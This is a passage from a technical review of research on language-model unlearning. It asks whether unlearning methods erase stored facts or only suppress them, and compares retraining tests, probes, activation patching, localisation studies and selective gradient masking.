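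Tests that retrain an unlearned model on the removed facts are less useful for finding leftover knowledge, because the model could answer correctly after learning the facts afresh. If it learns them faster than a model that had never seen them, it may have kept the original store, a backup copy or only a few useful features, but we can't tell which from the speed.

Recovery can also come from repairing general damage. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) retrained unlearned versions of four models. In three of them, retraining restored the most knowledge after the unlearning methods that had seemed most successful. Gradient ascent had nearly destroyed one model, Zephyr 7B. Retraining raised its accuracy on the unlearned material by 16.5 percentage points, but also raised its accuracy on general questions from 26.3% to 54.5%.

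So retraining had restored the model's general ability to answer questions, and the forgotten facts came back with everything else. That general recovery can explain the result without a missed copy or a dedicated suppressor. But three badly damaged versions of Llama 3.1 8B stayed broken and recovered at most 1.2 points. Those models may still contain the facts, since a model that can barely answer anything would fail these questions either way.

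### Facts learned from several paraphrases

If a model reads a fact worded in several ways, it might store the fact more than once. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026) tested how paraphrases affect unlearning, although they didn't count how many copies of each fact the models stored. They fine-tuned models on invented facts about families and authors, using either one description of each fact or three paraphrases. They then tried to make the models forget some of the facts.

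To score the results, they compared how fast the models lost the facts they should forget and the facts they should keep. A score of 0.5 means that both disappeared at the same rate, and a higher score means that unlearning was more selective. The table shows the results for gradient ascent with one new description of each forgotten fact:

| Facts with three paraphrases in training | Llama 2 7B, families | Gemma 2 2B, families | Llama 2 7B, authors |
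|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Only those to forget | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Only those to keep | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| All | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

Facts were harder to unlearn when they were the only ones with paraphrases. We would expect this if each paraphrase created another copy of the fact. But all the models trained for the same number of passes through the data, so a fact with three paraphrases also appeared three times as often. The model may have learned it more strongly in one place. Training some models on the same sentence repeated three times would help separate the effect of repetition from the effect of variety.

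In the last row, unlearning became easier when every fact had paraphrases. Wu and colleagues suggest that paraphrases help a model organise its knowledge in a way that makes single facts easier to target. The result doesn't rule out extra copies, because the score compares forgotten facts with retained ones and doesn't measure how many copies each fact had. If paraphrases gave every fact an extra copy, both groups would become harder to remove, and the score might not change much.

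The study also suggests that the difficulty can come from facts being stored together. When paragraphs mixed family facts to be forgotten with ones to be kept, gradient ascent scored only 0.50 on Llama and 0.47 on Gemma. When each fact had its own sentence within the paragraph, the scores rose to 0.61 and 0.57. Wu and colleagues think that mixed wording ties the facts together in training. If so, an edit might reach the right place and still fail because it can't remove one fact without damaging others stored there.

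All of these facts came from fine-tuning, and the researchers didn't test whether retraining would restore them. Given how differently the birthdays in Deeb and Roger's study behaved, the findings may not carry over to facts learned in the original training.

### Looking inside the unlearned model

Retraining changes the model it is supposed to test. Researchers can instead look for leftover information in the unlearned model's hidden states. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, trained simple classifiers to tell from these states whether a question belonged to the set of forgotten facts. They used this to divide the information available in the original model into two parts:

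information in original model = unlearned knowledge + residual knowledge

Unlearned knowledge is available only from the original model, while residual knowledge is available from both the original and the unlearned model. The paper calls residual knowledge "redundant" in the sense that the two models share it, not that one model holds spare copies.

For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU, the results were as follows, in bits:

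| Method | Unlearned knowledge | Residual knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| Gradient difference | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| NPO | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| SimNPO | 0.67 | 0.14 |
| RMU | 0.81 | 0.08 |
| Retrained without the facts | – | 0.002 |

NPO and SimNPO treat the answers to be forgotten as examples of bad responses. All five methods left more residual knowledge than retraining from scratch, and gradient ascent left the most. Models with more residual knowledge also tended to be more vulnerable to fine-tuning attacks, with correlations between 0.60 and 0.71 across three model families.

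These numbers are rough estimates, however. The two columns should add up to the same total for every method, because that total depends only on the original model, but the sums range from 0.63 to 0.89 bits.

The classifiers also detect only whether a question is in the forgotten set. A model could recognise a question about Honus Wagner as one it was trained to avoid even if it no longer stores which sport he played. The audit could also miss knowledge that remains. It found very little residual knowledge after RMU, yet Deeb and Roger could recover most of what RMU had supposedly removed. Goel and colleagues took their estimates from the last hidden layer, where a disturbance in an earlier layer could have scrambled the signal even if the stored facts were intact.

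The audit therefore can't show whether unlearning missed a copy of the information or only suppressed it. Goel and colleagues leave locating the information to later work and suggest applying the audit to individual layers or heads.

#### Putting hidden states back into the original model

*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) tests for suppression more directly. Its method takes hidden states from the unlearned model at the positions where the answer should appear and inserts them into the original model, which can still decode them. If the original model then gives the answer with nearly its usual probability, the inserted states may still contain the fact.

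The original model's remaining layers might also supply the fact. To allow for this, the researchers first insert hidden states from a model trained without the forgotten facts and measure how far the answer's probability falls. If unlearning has erased a fact at a given layer, the unlearned model's states should cause about the same fall. A smaller fall suggests the fact is still there.

Applying this test to the subject's tokens could help separate the two explanations. Researchers would take the vector at "Wagner" from the unlearned model, just after the layers that originally stored his sport, and insert it into the original model. If the vector still carried "baseball", the original store would have survived and the block must come later. If it carried no more information about his sport than the vector from a model that never learned the fact, but retraining on other facts still revived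 the answer, the information would have to be elsewhere. This second result would be much better evidence of a missed copy than recovery alone.

### Self-repair after unlearning

No study appears to have measured self-repair in an unlearned model. McGrath and colleagues, and Rushing and Nanda, disabled components in models with unedited weights. *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (2026) comes closer by using a model's circuits to estimate how hard a sample will be to unlearn, but that estimate does not show whether backups take over after unlearning.

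We don't know whether unlearning activates backups, weakens them or leaves them unchanged. An ablation removes a component suddenly and leaves the weights of later layers as they were. Unlearning changes the weights over many steps and can change those in later layers too. In the gradient example, the backup begins to contribute as training weakens the primary path, and training then starts to weaken the backup too.

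Whether a model's backups respond might also depend on how it suppresses an answer. In GPT-2 small, *Copy Suppression* (2023) found that removing the correct name's direction from the residual stream made little difference to most backup heads. An edit that only subtracts the "baseball" direction might therefore leave similar backups inactive, whereas one that disables the primary heads could activate them.

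Researchers could test this by ablating the same reader before and after unlearning and comparing how later components respond. They would need many prompts, because self-repair varies greatly between prompts even in an unedited model. They should also record the reader's direct effect before ablating it. If the reader still raises "baseball" strongly in the unlearned model and another component cancels it, the fact is suppressed. If the reader no longer raises the answer but a different head does, the edit has missed a backup reader. The vector at "Wagner" would then show whether both readers had relied on the same store.

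## Does aiming an edit at the place of storage remove a fact more fully?

If heads read Honus Wagner's sport from a shared store, editing that store should stop all of them from retrieving it, including backup heads that an edit to the heads themselves might miss. The advantage should be clearest when a question takes an unusual form, because the model may then rely on those backups.

Such an edit requires *localisation*, which means finding the parts of a model responsible for a piece of knowledge. Researchers disagree about whether localisation helps, partly because they have used different methods to locate facts and different criteria for success.

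### Editing the lookup layers

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B in *Mechanistic Unlearning*. They distinguished *fact lookup*, in which MLP layers add a subject's attributes to the vector at the subject's name, from *attribute extraction*, in which later heads and MLP layers turn an attribute into the answer. Fact lookup roughly corresponds to the store, and attribute extraction to the readers.

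They located the lookup layers for athletes by training probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict each athlete's sport from the model's activations after each layer. The probes' accuracy rose sharply in layers 2 to 7 of Gemma-7B and 2 to 8 of the other two models, so the researchers treated the MLPs in those layers as the place where the facts are stored. Google DeepMind had found a similar range in Pythia 2.8B.

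Probes of this kind need a small set of possible answers, which Counterfact doesn't have, so for its facts Guo and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They used path patching to find the components that affected the answer directly, which they took to be the readers. They then looked for the MLP layers that affected the answer most through those readers.

They compared this approach with causal tracing, which restores parts of a damaged run, and attribution patching, a faster approximation based on gradients. Both methods judge a component only by its effect on the final answer. A component that reads a fact can affect the answer as much as one that stores it, so these methods may select either. For one set of 16 Counterfact facts, attribution patching selected half of the parameters in the extraction heads and 9% of those in the lookup layers. Causal tracing selected 30% and 36%,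 respectively.

The researchers then fine-tuned only the selected weights, using the same number of parameters for each of the three approaches and for a random selection. They also tried training all the MLP layers and the whole model.

#### Asking in another format

In one test, the models had to forget that basketball players play basketball. The table shows how often they still gave the right sport, first in the format used for unlearning and then in multiple-choice questions. The last column gives their accuracy on MMLU exam questions, where a fall would indicate general damage.

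| Weights trained | Usual format | Multiple choice | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup layers | 0.2% | 11.0% | 61.3% |
| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 61.1% |
| Chosen by attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 60.2% |
| Random components | 95.2% | 82.2% | 61.2% |
| All MLP layers | 0.0% | 27.9% | 60.6% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 59.5% |

The edit guided by attribution patching worked perfectly in the usual format, but the model still chose the right sport in more than three-quarters of the multiple-choice questions. We would expect this if the edit had disabled some of the components that read the facts but left the stored facts intact. After the edit to the lookup layers, the multiple-choice format recovered very little.

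However, training the whole model or all the MLP layers also worked well. The questions offered four sports, so a model that knew nothing about the players would be right about 25% of the time, and both of these edits came close to that level. A score of 11% is below chance, which suggests that the model had learned to avoid "basketball" rather than just losing the information. The lookup edit's clearest advantage over training the whole model was slightly less damage to MMLU accuracy.

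The lookup edit had a larger advantage when the researchers replaced facts instead of removing them. They gave 16 or 64 athletes a false sport, chosen from the other two in the dataset. Only the lookup edits carried over meaningfully to multiple-choice questions, and after them the models chose the new sport more than 40 percentage points more often than after any other edit. Lookup edits also did best on multiple-choice questions about Counterfact facts. When the researchers changed every player of one sport to golf, most approaches did about equally well.

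#### What retraining and probes recovered

Guo and colleagues also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half, much as Deeb and Roger did. Retraining recovered as much as 63% of the forgotten information after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after lookup edits. If these figures are accuracies, 20% is again below chance, since there were only three sports. The models may have kept answering with the false sport they had learned, which would hide any remaining trace of the true one.

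The lookup edits resisted retraining best, but edits that trained the whole model, all the MLP layers or a random selection came close. This result is stronger evidence against choosing weights by causal tracing than for choosing the lookup layers. On Counterfact, retraining restored no more than 7% accuracy after any of the edits, so that test couldn't distinguish them well.

Probes gave more direct evidence about the store. Guo and colleagues trained them on athletes whose facts they hadn't changed, then applied them to the edited athletes. After edits guided by the two tracing methods, the probes' peak accuracy in identifying the true sport in early layers was almost 100%, so the store was evidently still working and the edit must have acted later. After lookup edits, the probes identified the true sport least often and began to predict the false one in earlier layers.

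But each probe output only the highest-scoring sport. If the edited layers wrote "football" strongly and still wrote "baseball" weakly, the probe would output "football". The result shows that the false sport had displaced the true one in the vector, but it doesn't show that the weights no longer held the true one. In Gemma-2-9B, training the whole model or all the MLP layers did about as well on this test as the targeted edit.

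To see which weights an unrestricted edit would target, the researchers also trained a mask that could switch off about 6 million weights anywhere in the model. It switched off 1.3% of the weights in the extraction heads, which read facts, but only 0.10% in the lookup MLPs, which store them. The share in the extraction MLPs was almost as low, at 0.12%.

Guo and colleagues confined their lookup edits to MLP layers, even though they had found attention heads after layer 2 that affected how the models represented an athlete's sport. They thought these heads might serve other functions, such as combining the pieces of a name. If some of the heads also store facts, the edits would have missed some of the stored information.

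### Evidence that location doesn't predict success

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether causal tracing shows which layer to edit. They took 652 Counterfact facts that GPT-J knew and measured how much of the right answer's probability returned when they restored the MLP outputs around a given layer. They then edited that layer to produce a false answer, using ROME, the single-layer method that Meng and colleagues had developed. They scored each edit by

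rewrite score = (*p*′ − *p*) / (1 − *p*)

where *p* is the probability of the false answer before the edit and *p*′ is its probability afterwards. If an edit raises that probability from 0.2 to 0.9, the score is 0.7/0.8, or 0.875.

If editing a fact works best where it is stored, edits should score higher at layers with a large tracing effect. The correlation between edit score and tracing effect was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's default in GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers. Tracing suggested that many facts were stored in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet ROME could overwrite them from layer 6.

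The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in the scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. One reason may be that ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer the researchers tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But this can't be the whole reason. Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and several other goals. Across all of these, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, yet tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

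The closest of those goals to unlearning was to erase a fact by lowering the probability of the true answer, and tracing was no more useful for it. However, the researchers measured success only by the model's output, so an edit that suppressed a fact would have scored as well as one that removed it from storage.

*Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang et al., 2025) re-examined unlearning methods that update only selected regions of a model. It rejects the assumption that the location of the updated parameters in itself indicates effective removal. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset et al., 2026) cites the study as evidence that successful unlearning isn't causally related to targeting the parameters identified as storing the information. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning methods, describes controlled experiments in which changing randomly selected regions worked equally well, which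 suggests that forgetting doesn't require a fixed set of parameters.

In Guo and colleagues' basketball test, by contrast, training randomly chosen components hardly affected the model's answers. That may be partly because they used the learning rate that suited causal tracing instead of tuning one for the random selection.

### Why might an edit work in the wrong place?

Redundancy is one possible explanation. If a model stores a fact in two independent places, an edit confined to one of them can change the answer only by suppressing or outweighing the other's output. Edits in many other places could do the same, so targeting either store would offer no special advantage.

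The same result is possible with a single store. Suppose layers 16 to 20 add 3.0 to the logit of "baseball", and an edit at layer 6 makes the model add 5.0 to the logit of "hockey". The model now answers "hockey", although the layers that hold the old fact are unchanged. Hase and colleagues similarly propose that many layers *could* store a given fact, even though only some do, and that a new association in one layer can override what other layers have accumulated. But they note that it is surprising for an edit to work at so many depths, because later layers depend on receiving the right input from earlier ones.

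An unlearning method may not need to write a new association, because it can train a suppressor in any region that can influence the output. A randomly chosen region with millions of weights probably offers many ways to do this.

The localisation may also be at fault. Causal tracing measures where the model's activations carry information about a fact, which may not be where editing the weights works best. Restoring several layers at once makes the location less precise, although Hase and colleagues got similar results when they edited five layers to match the five they had restored.

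These explanations differ in what remains inside the model after an edit. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, the true sport was still easy to read from the early layers after edits guided by tracing. The original store had survived, so the edits must have suppressed or overridden the fact, and we don't need a second store to explain why they failed when the fact was tested in another format. The failure of localisation to predict which edits succeed is therefore weak evidence of redundancy.

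The two studies also conflict much less when compared on the same measure. When Guo and colleagues replaced facts and asked about them in the format used for training, all their ways of choosing weights worked about equally well, as Hase and colleagues' results would suggest. The methods differed in other formats, in the probes and after retraining, but Hase and colleagues used none of these tests to judge their edits.

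*Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) located "concept vectors", parameter vectors that encode particular concepts, in two open models. Existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors and mostly suppressed their use when the model ran. Ablating the vectors themselves removed the associated knowledge and made it harder to extract with adversarial prompts. According to Guo and colleagues, an earlier version of the study also tried to unlearn by training the MLP layers that contain the vectors, but found no practical method that removed the remaining information. Knowing the right layer may not be enough if training can still suppress the fact there without removing it.

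### When researchers choose where a fact is stored

Localisation methods are hard to check on an ordinary model because nobody knows where its facts are stored. Comparing one method with another shows only whether they agree. Boglioni and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing where the facts would be stored before the model learned them.

Researchers continued training two OLMo models, with about 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on text about 1,200 invented people, including their email addresses, phone numbers, birth cities and driver's licence numbers. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group a different 5% of the eligible weights, scattered at random. Training on text about a person could update only the weights assigned to that person's group, while training on ordinary text updated all the weights. The researchers planned to remove the facts about three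 of the groups and keep the facts about the other three.

They then applied three existing unlearning methods. *AlphaEdit*, a descendant of ROME, changes selected MLP layers. *MemFlex* uses gradients to choose which modules to update. *SimNPO*, one of the methods that Goel and colleagues audited, can change any weight. For comparison, they added *OracleGrad*, which applies gradient difference only to the weights assigned to the groups to be forgotten.

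To see whether each method had changed the right weights, they calculated the probability that a random weight from the forgotten groups' region would score higher for change than a random weight outside it. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is what chance would give. The table shows results for email addresses in the smaller model, where "reproduced" means the share of answer tokens that the model still got right:

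| Method | Forgotten answers reproduced | Retained answers reproduced | Localisation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2% | 58.8% | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 36.8% | 98.0% | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 17.7% | 100% | 0.515 |
| OracleGrad | 1.6% | 100% | 0.915 |

SimNPO removed most of the answers from the output but scored barely above chance for location, so a good result at the output is very weak evidence that an edit reached the store. OracleGrad's high localisation score is unsurprising because the researchers gave it the location. Its more important result is how well such a simple method worked with that information. In the larger model, unlearning email addresses with SimNPO lowered MMLU accuracy by 28.8 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for OracleGrad.

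OracleGrad wasn't always better at removing answers. The larger model still reproduced 11.0% of the tokens in phone numbers it was meant to forget after OracleGrad, but only 1.1% after SimNPO.

To test whether the information could return, Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned the models on personal details of other people. They then asked the models 200 times about each of 100 people whose details the edits had targeted, and counted how many people had a detail leaked at least once. For email addresses, OracleGrad leaked details of the fewest people, and the two localisation methods leaked details of many. For phone and licence numbers, SimNPO was as resistant as OracleGrad. MemFlex leaked nobody's phone number in the larger model, an exception the researchers couldn't explain.

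#### What this says about stores

The experiment limited which weights could hold a fact, but not how many copies they held. Each group's weights were spread over almost the whole network, so a fact could have been stored once across many layers or several times. The model probably also learned to use some of these weights to read the fact. OracleGrad could change all of them at once, so it tests the effect of editing all the weights involved in learning a fact. It doesn't show that editing the weights that store a fact would work better than editing those that read it.

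The leak test was also fairly mild. It followed the same procedure as the models' earlier instruction tuning, which trained only the last two layers. If OracleGrad had suppressed a fact in an earlier layer, retraining the last two might not have undone the suppression. None of the four methods applied gradient difference to a random region of the same size, so we can't tell exactly how much of OracleGrad's success came from where it made the edit.

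The experiment is also not a fair test of whether AlphaEdit can find facts in ordinary models. AlphaEdit edited layers 4 to 8 because earlier studies found that models tend to store facts there, but the researchers had deliberately stored these facts outside those layers as well.

### Small models close to capacity

A model with little spare capacity should have fewer extra copies of its facts. In *Behemoth*, Iofinova and Alistarh (2026) trained small models from scratch on datasets whose facts the models could barely hold. Each model had 31 million parameters in six blocks, each with an attention layer and an MLP layer. In the simplest dataset, 120,000 invented subjects each had six attributes, with 400 possible values per attribute. The model learned about 95% of these facts.

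Iofinova and Alistarh then changed one or ten facts by fine-tuning every subset of the blocks, using only the MLP layers, only the attention layers or both. Training a single MLP or attention layer could be enough to make the change while preserving the other facts, and training any two blocks was always enough. For a single fact, training more blocks tended to make the model less accurate on everything else. For ten facts, the best results came from training only the first and last MLP layers or only the last attention layer.

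As in Hase and colleagues' experiment, success at so many layers doesn't mean that each one held a copy of the fact.

Activation patching, which closely resembles causal tracing, helped to choose the layer for ROME but not for fine-tuning. It highlighted the first block at the subject's tokens, where ROME worked best, but fine-tuning preserved the model's other knowledge better in the last block. ROME may need to act where the model processes the subject because it ties the new answer to the subject, while fine-tuning can change the answer close to the output.

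#### Forgetting one fact and keeping its twin

The researchers also built a dataset in which two attributes always had matching values, so either one revealed the other. To make the model forget the first attribute, they trained it to give the same answer for every subject. Full fine-tuning achieved this but left the second attribute almost intact. Since the second attribute still revealed the first, the information must have remained in the model.

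In these tests, editing a single fact with ROME always changed the first attribute, but the second changed with it only 90% of the time. The model seems to have stored the two attributes partly together and partly separately.

In a third dataset, one fact followed from two others. If Mary works at Acme and Acme is in Springfield, then Mary lives in Springfield. The model apparently stored each person's home separately, although working it out from the other two facts would have saved space. The number of subjects it could learn accurately fell from about 120,000 to 80,000, and changing where someone worked had practically no effect on the model's answer about where they lived. An edit would then have to change both the stored answer and the facts that imply it, even if each were stored in only one place.

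Iofinova and Alistarh estimate that their simplest model held about 0.65 bits per parameter when full, well below the roughly 2 bits that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, and they attribute the difference to inefficient use of the parameters. A model can therefore stop learning new facts before it has eliminated every kind of redundancy.

### Training that confines knowledge

Developers could avoid searching for a fact by controlling where the model learns it. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) used *selective gradient masking* for this in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*. They trained six models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and reserved a small part of each for biology: one of the 32 attention heads in every layer, along with 64 of the 4,096 MLP units.

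The method treats training text in three ways:

- Biology articles update only the reserved weights.
- For a random tenth of the other text, the reserved weights are set to zero, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
- The remaining text updates all the weights as usual.

The first rule prevents articles labelled as biology from creating copies of the biology knowledge outside the reserved weights. The second discourages the model from using the reserved weights for other subjects. If both rules worked perfectly, deleting the reserved weights would remove every copy of the biology knowledge. An edit would have to reach one known region instead of an unknown number of stores.

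Wybitul and colleagues left the region in place and tested whether ordinary unlearning does less damage when a model keeps its knowledge of different subjects apart. They used the masking for between 0% and 100% of the training steps, always at the end of training, and confirmed that more masking separated the model's representations of biology from those of other subjects. They then tried three unlearning methods, none of which used information about the reserved weights.

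The models were compared once unlearning had raised the loss, a measure of prediction error, by 0.4 on biology text. With either a form of gradient ascent or RMU, the loss on other text rose about four times as much in the normally trained model as in the most separated models. With a third method, which pushes the weights away from their original values, it rose about 1.3 times as much, and the differences between models were within the range of error.

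Because the data and unlearning methods stayed the same, the difference must come from the models. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that the masking may have changed more than the separation between subjects. They measured only how much unlearning damaged the models for a given amount of forgetting, and didn't retrain them to see whether the biology knowledge would return. The study therefore shows that separation can make unlearning less harmful, but doesn't show that it makes unlearning more complete.

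#### What it costs

Developers have to decide what they may later want to remove, and label the relevant text, before or during training. Training on any text they miss can store copies of a fact outside the reserved region. This wasn't a problem in LACUNA because the researchers had invented the people, so ordinary text couldn't mention them, but a real person may appear in thousands of unlabelled documents. Wybitul and colleagues' articles on medicine and chemistry also contained unlabelled biology, and unlearning damaged the model's knowledge of those two neighbouring subjects more than its knowledge of others.

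The reserved region also has to be large enough to hold the facts, although a smaller one would be a more precise target for deletion. When Boglioni and colleagues gave each group only 1% or 2% of the eligible weights, neither model memorised the personal details well enough to be useful. At 5%, the models learned enough of them for the experiment, but fewer than with ordinary training. The models' general abilities changed little; the largest difference was about 4 percentage points on one benchmark.

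The LACUNA training also required extra computation, because it had to calculate gradients for all the weights and then discard most of them for text about the invented people. Storing a separate mask for each group would have taken too much memory, so the researchers packed up to 32 masks into a single number for each weight.

Finally, the region holds a whole category of knowledge. Deleting a region reserved for biology would remove far more than one dangerous fact, and deleting one group's region in LACUNA would affect everyone in that group. To remove only the fact of which sport Honus Wagner played, a developer would still have to find that fact within the region.

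### Which results apply to large pretrained models?

Guo and colleagues provide the most directly relevant results because they edited facts that models with 7 to 9 billion parameters had learned in their original training. They found that an edit can block the usual answer while leaving the stored fact intact. This probably applies to larger models too, since Deeb and Roger's retraining tests support the same conclusion. It is less certain that targeting the lookup layers will work better than training the whole model, because the advantage was small or absent in several tests and the work covered only simple facts, many of them about three sports.

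Hase and colleagues used older models with at most 6 billion parameters, so the exact correlations may not hold in other models. Their main lesson, that a successful edit at one layer doesn't prove the layer stored the fact, doesn't depend on model size. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) therefore treats evidence about location as one input in choosing which weights to update, and asks whether that choice should change as unlearning proceeds.

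LACUNA's models had up to 7 billion parameters, but they learned the personal details late, and in randomly chosen weights. Deeb and Roger's comparison with fine-tuned birthdays suggests that facts from the original training may be harder to remove. A real localisation method is also unlikely to match OracleGrad, which was given the exact locations where the facts could be stored.

We can learn little about a network with dozens of layers from which layers were best to edit in Behemoth's six-block models. A large model may also have much more spare capacity, and so more room for second copies of a fact. The partial separation of facts that imply each other is more worrying for unlearning in general, because it appeared even in a small model with little spare capacity.

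Selective masking could in principle work in a large model, but the evidence from Wybitul and colleagues covers only models of up to 254 million parameters. Boglioni and colleagues suggest confining memorised information to chosen weights or modules when training involves sensitive real-world data, since a dense model may not store it in any compact place by itself. This would help only with future models trained this way, because in existing models an edit still has to deal with facts wherever ordinary training put them.
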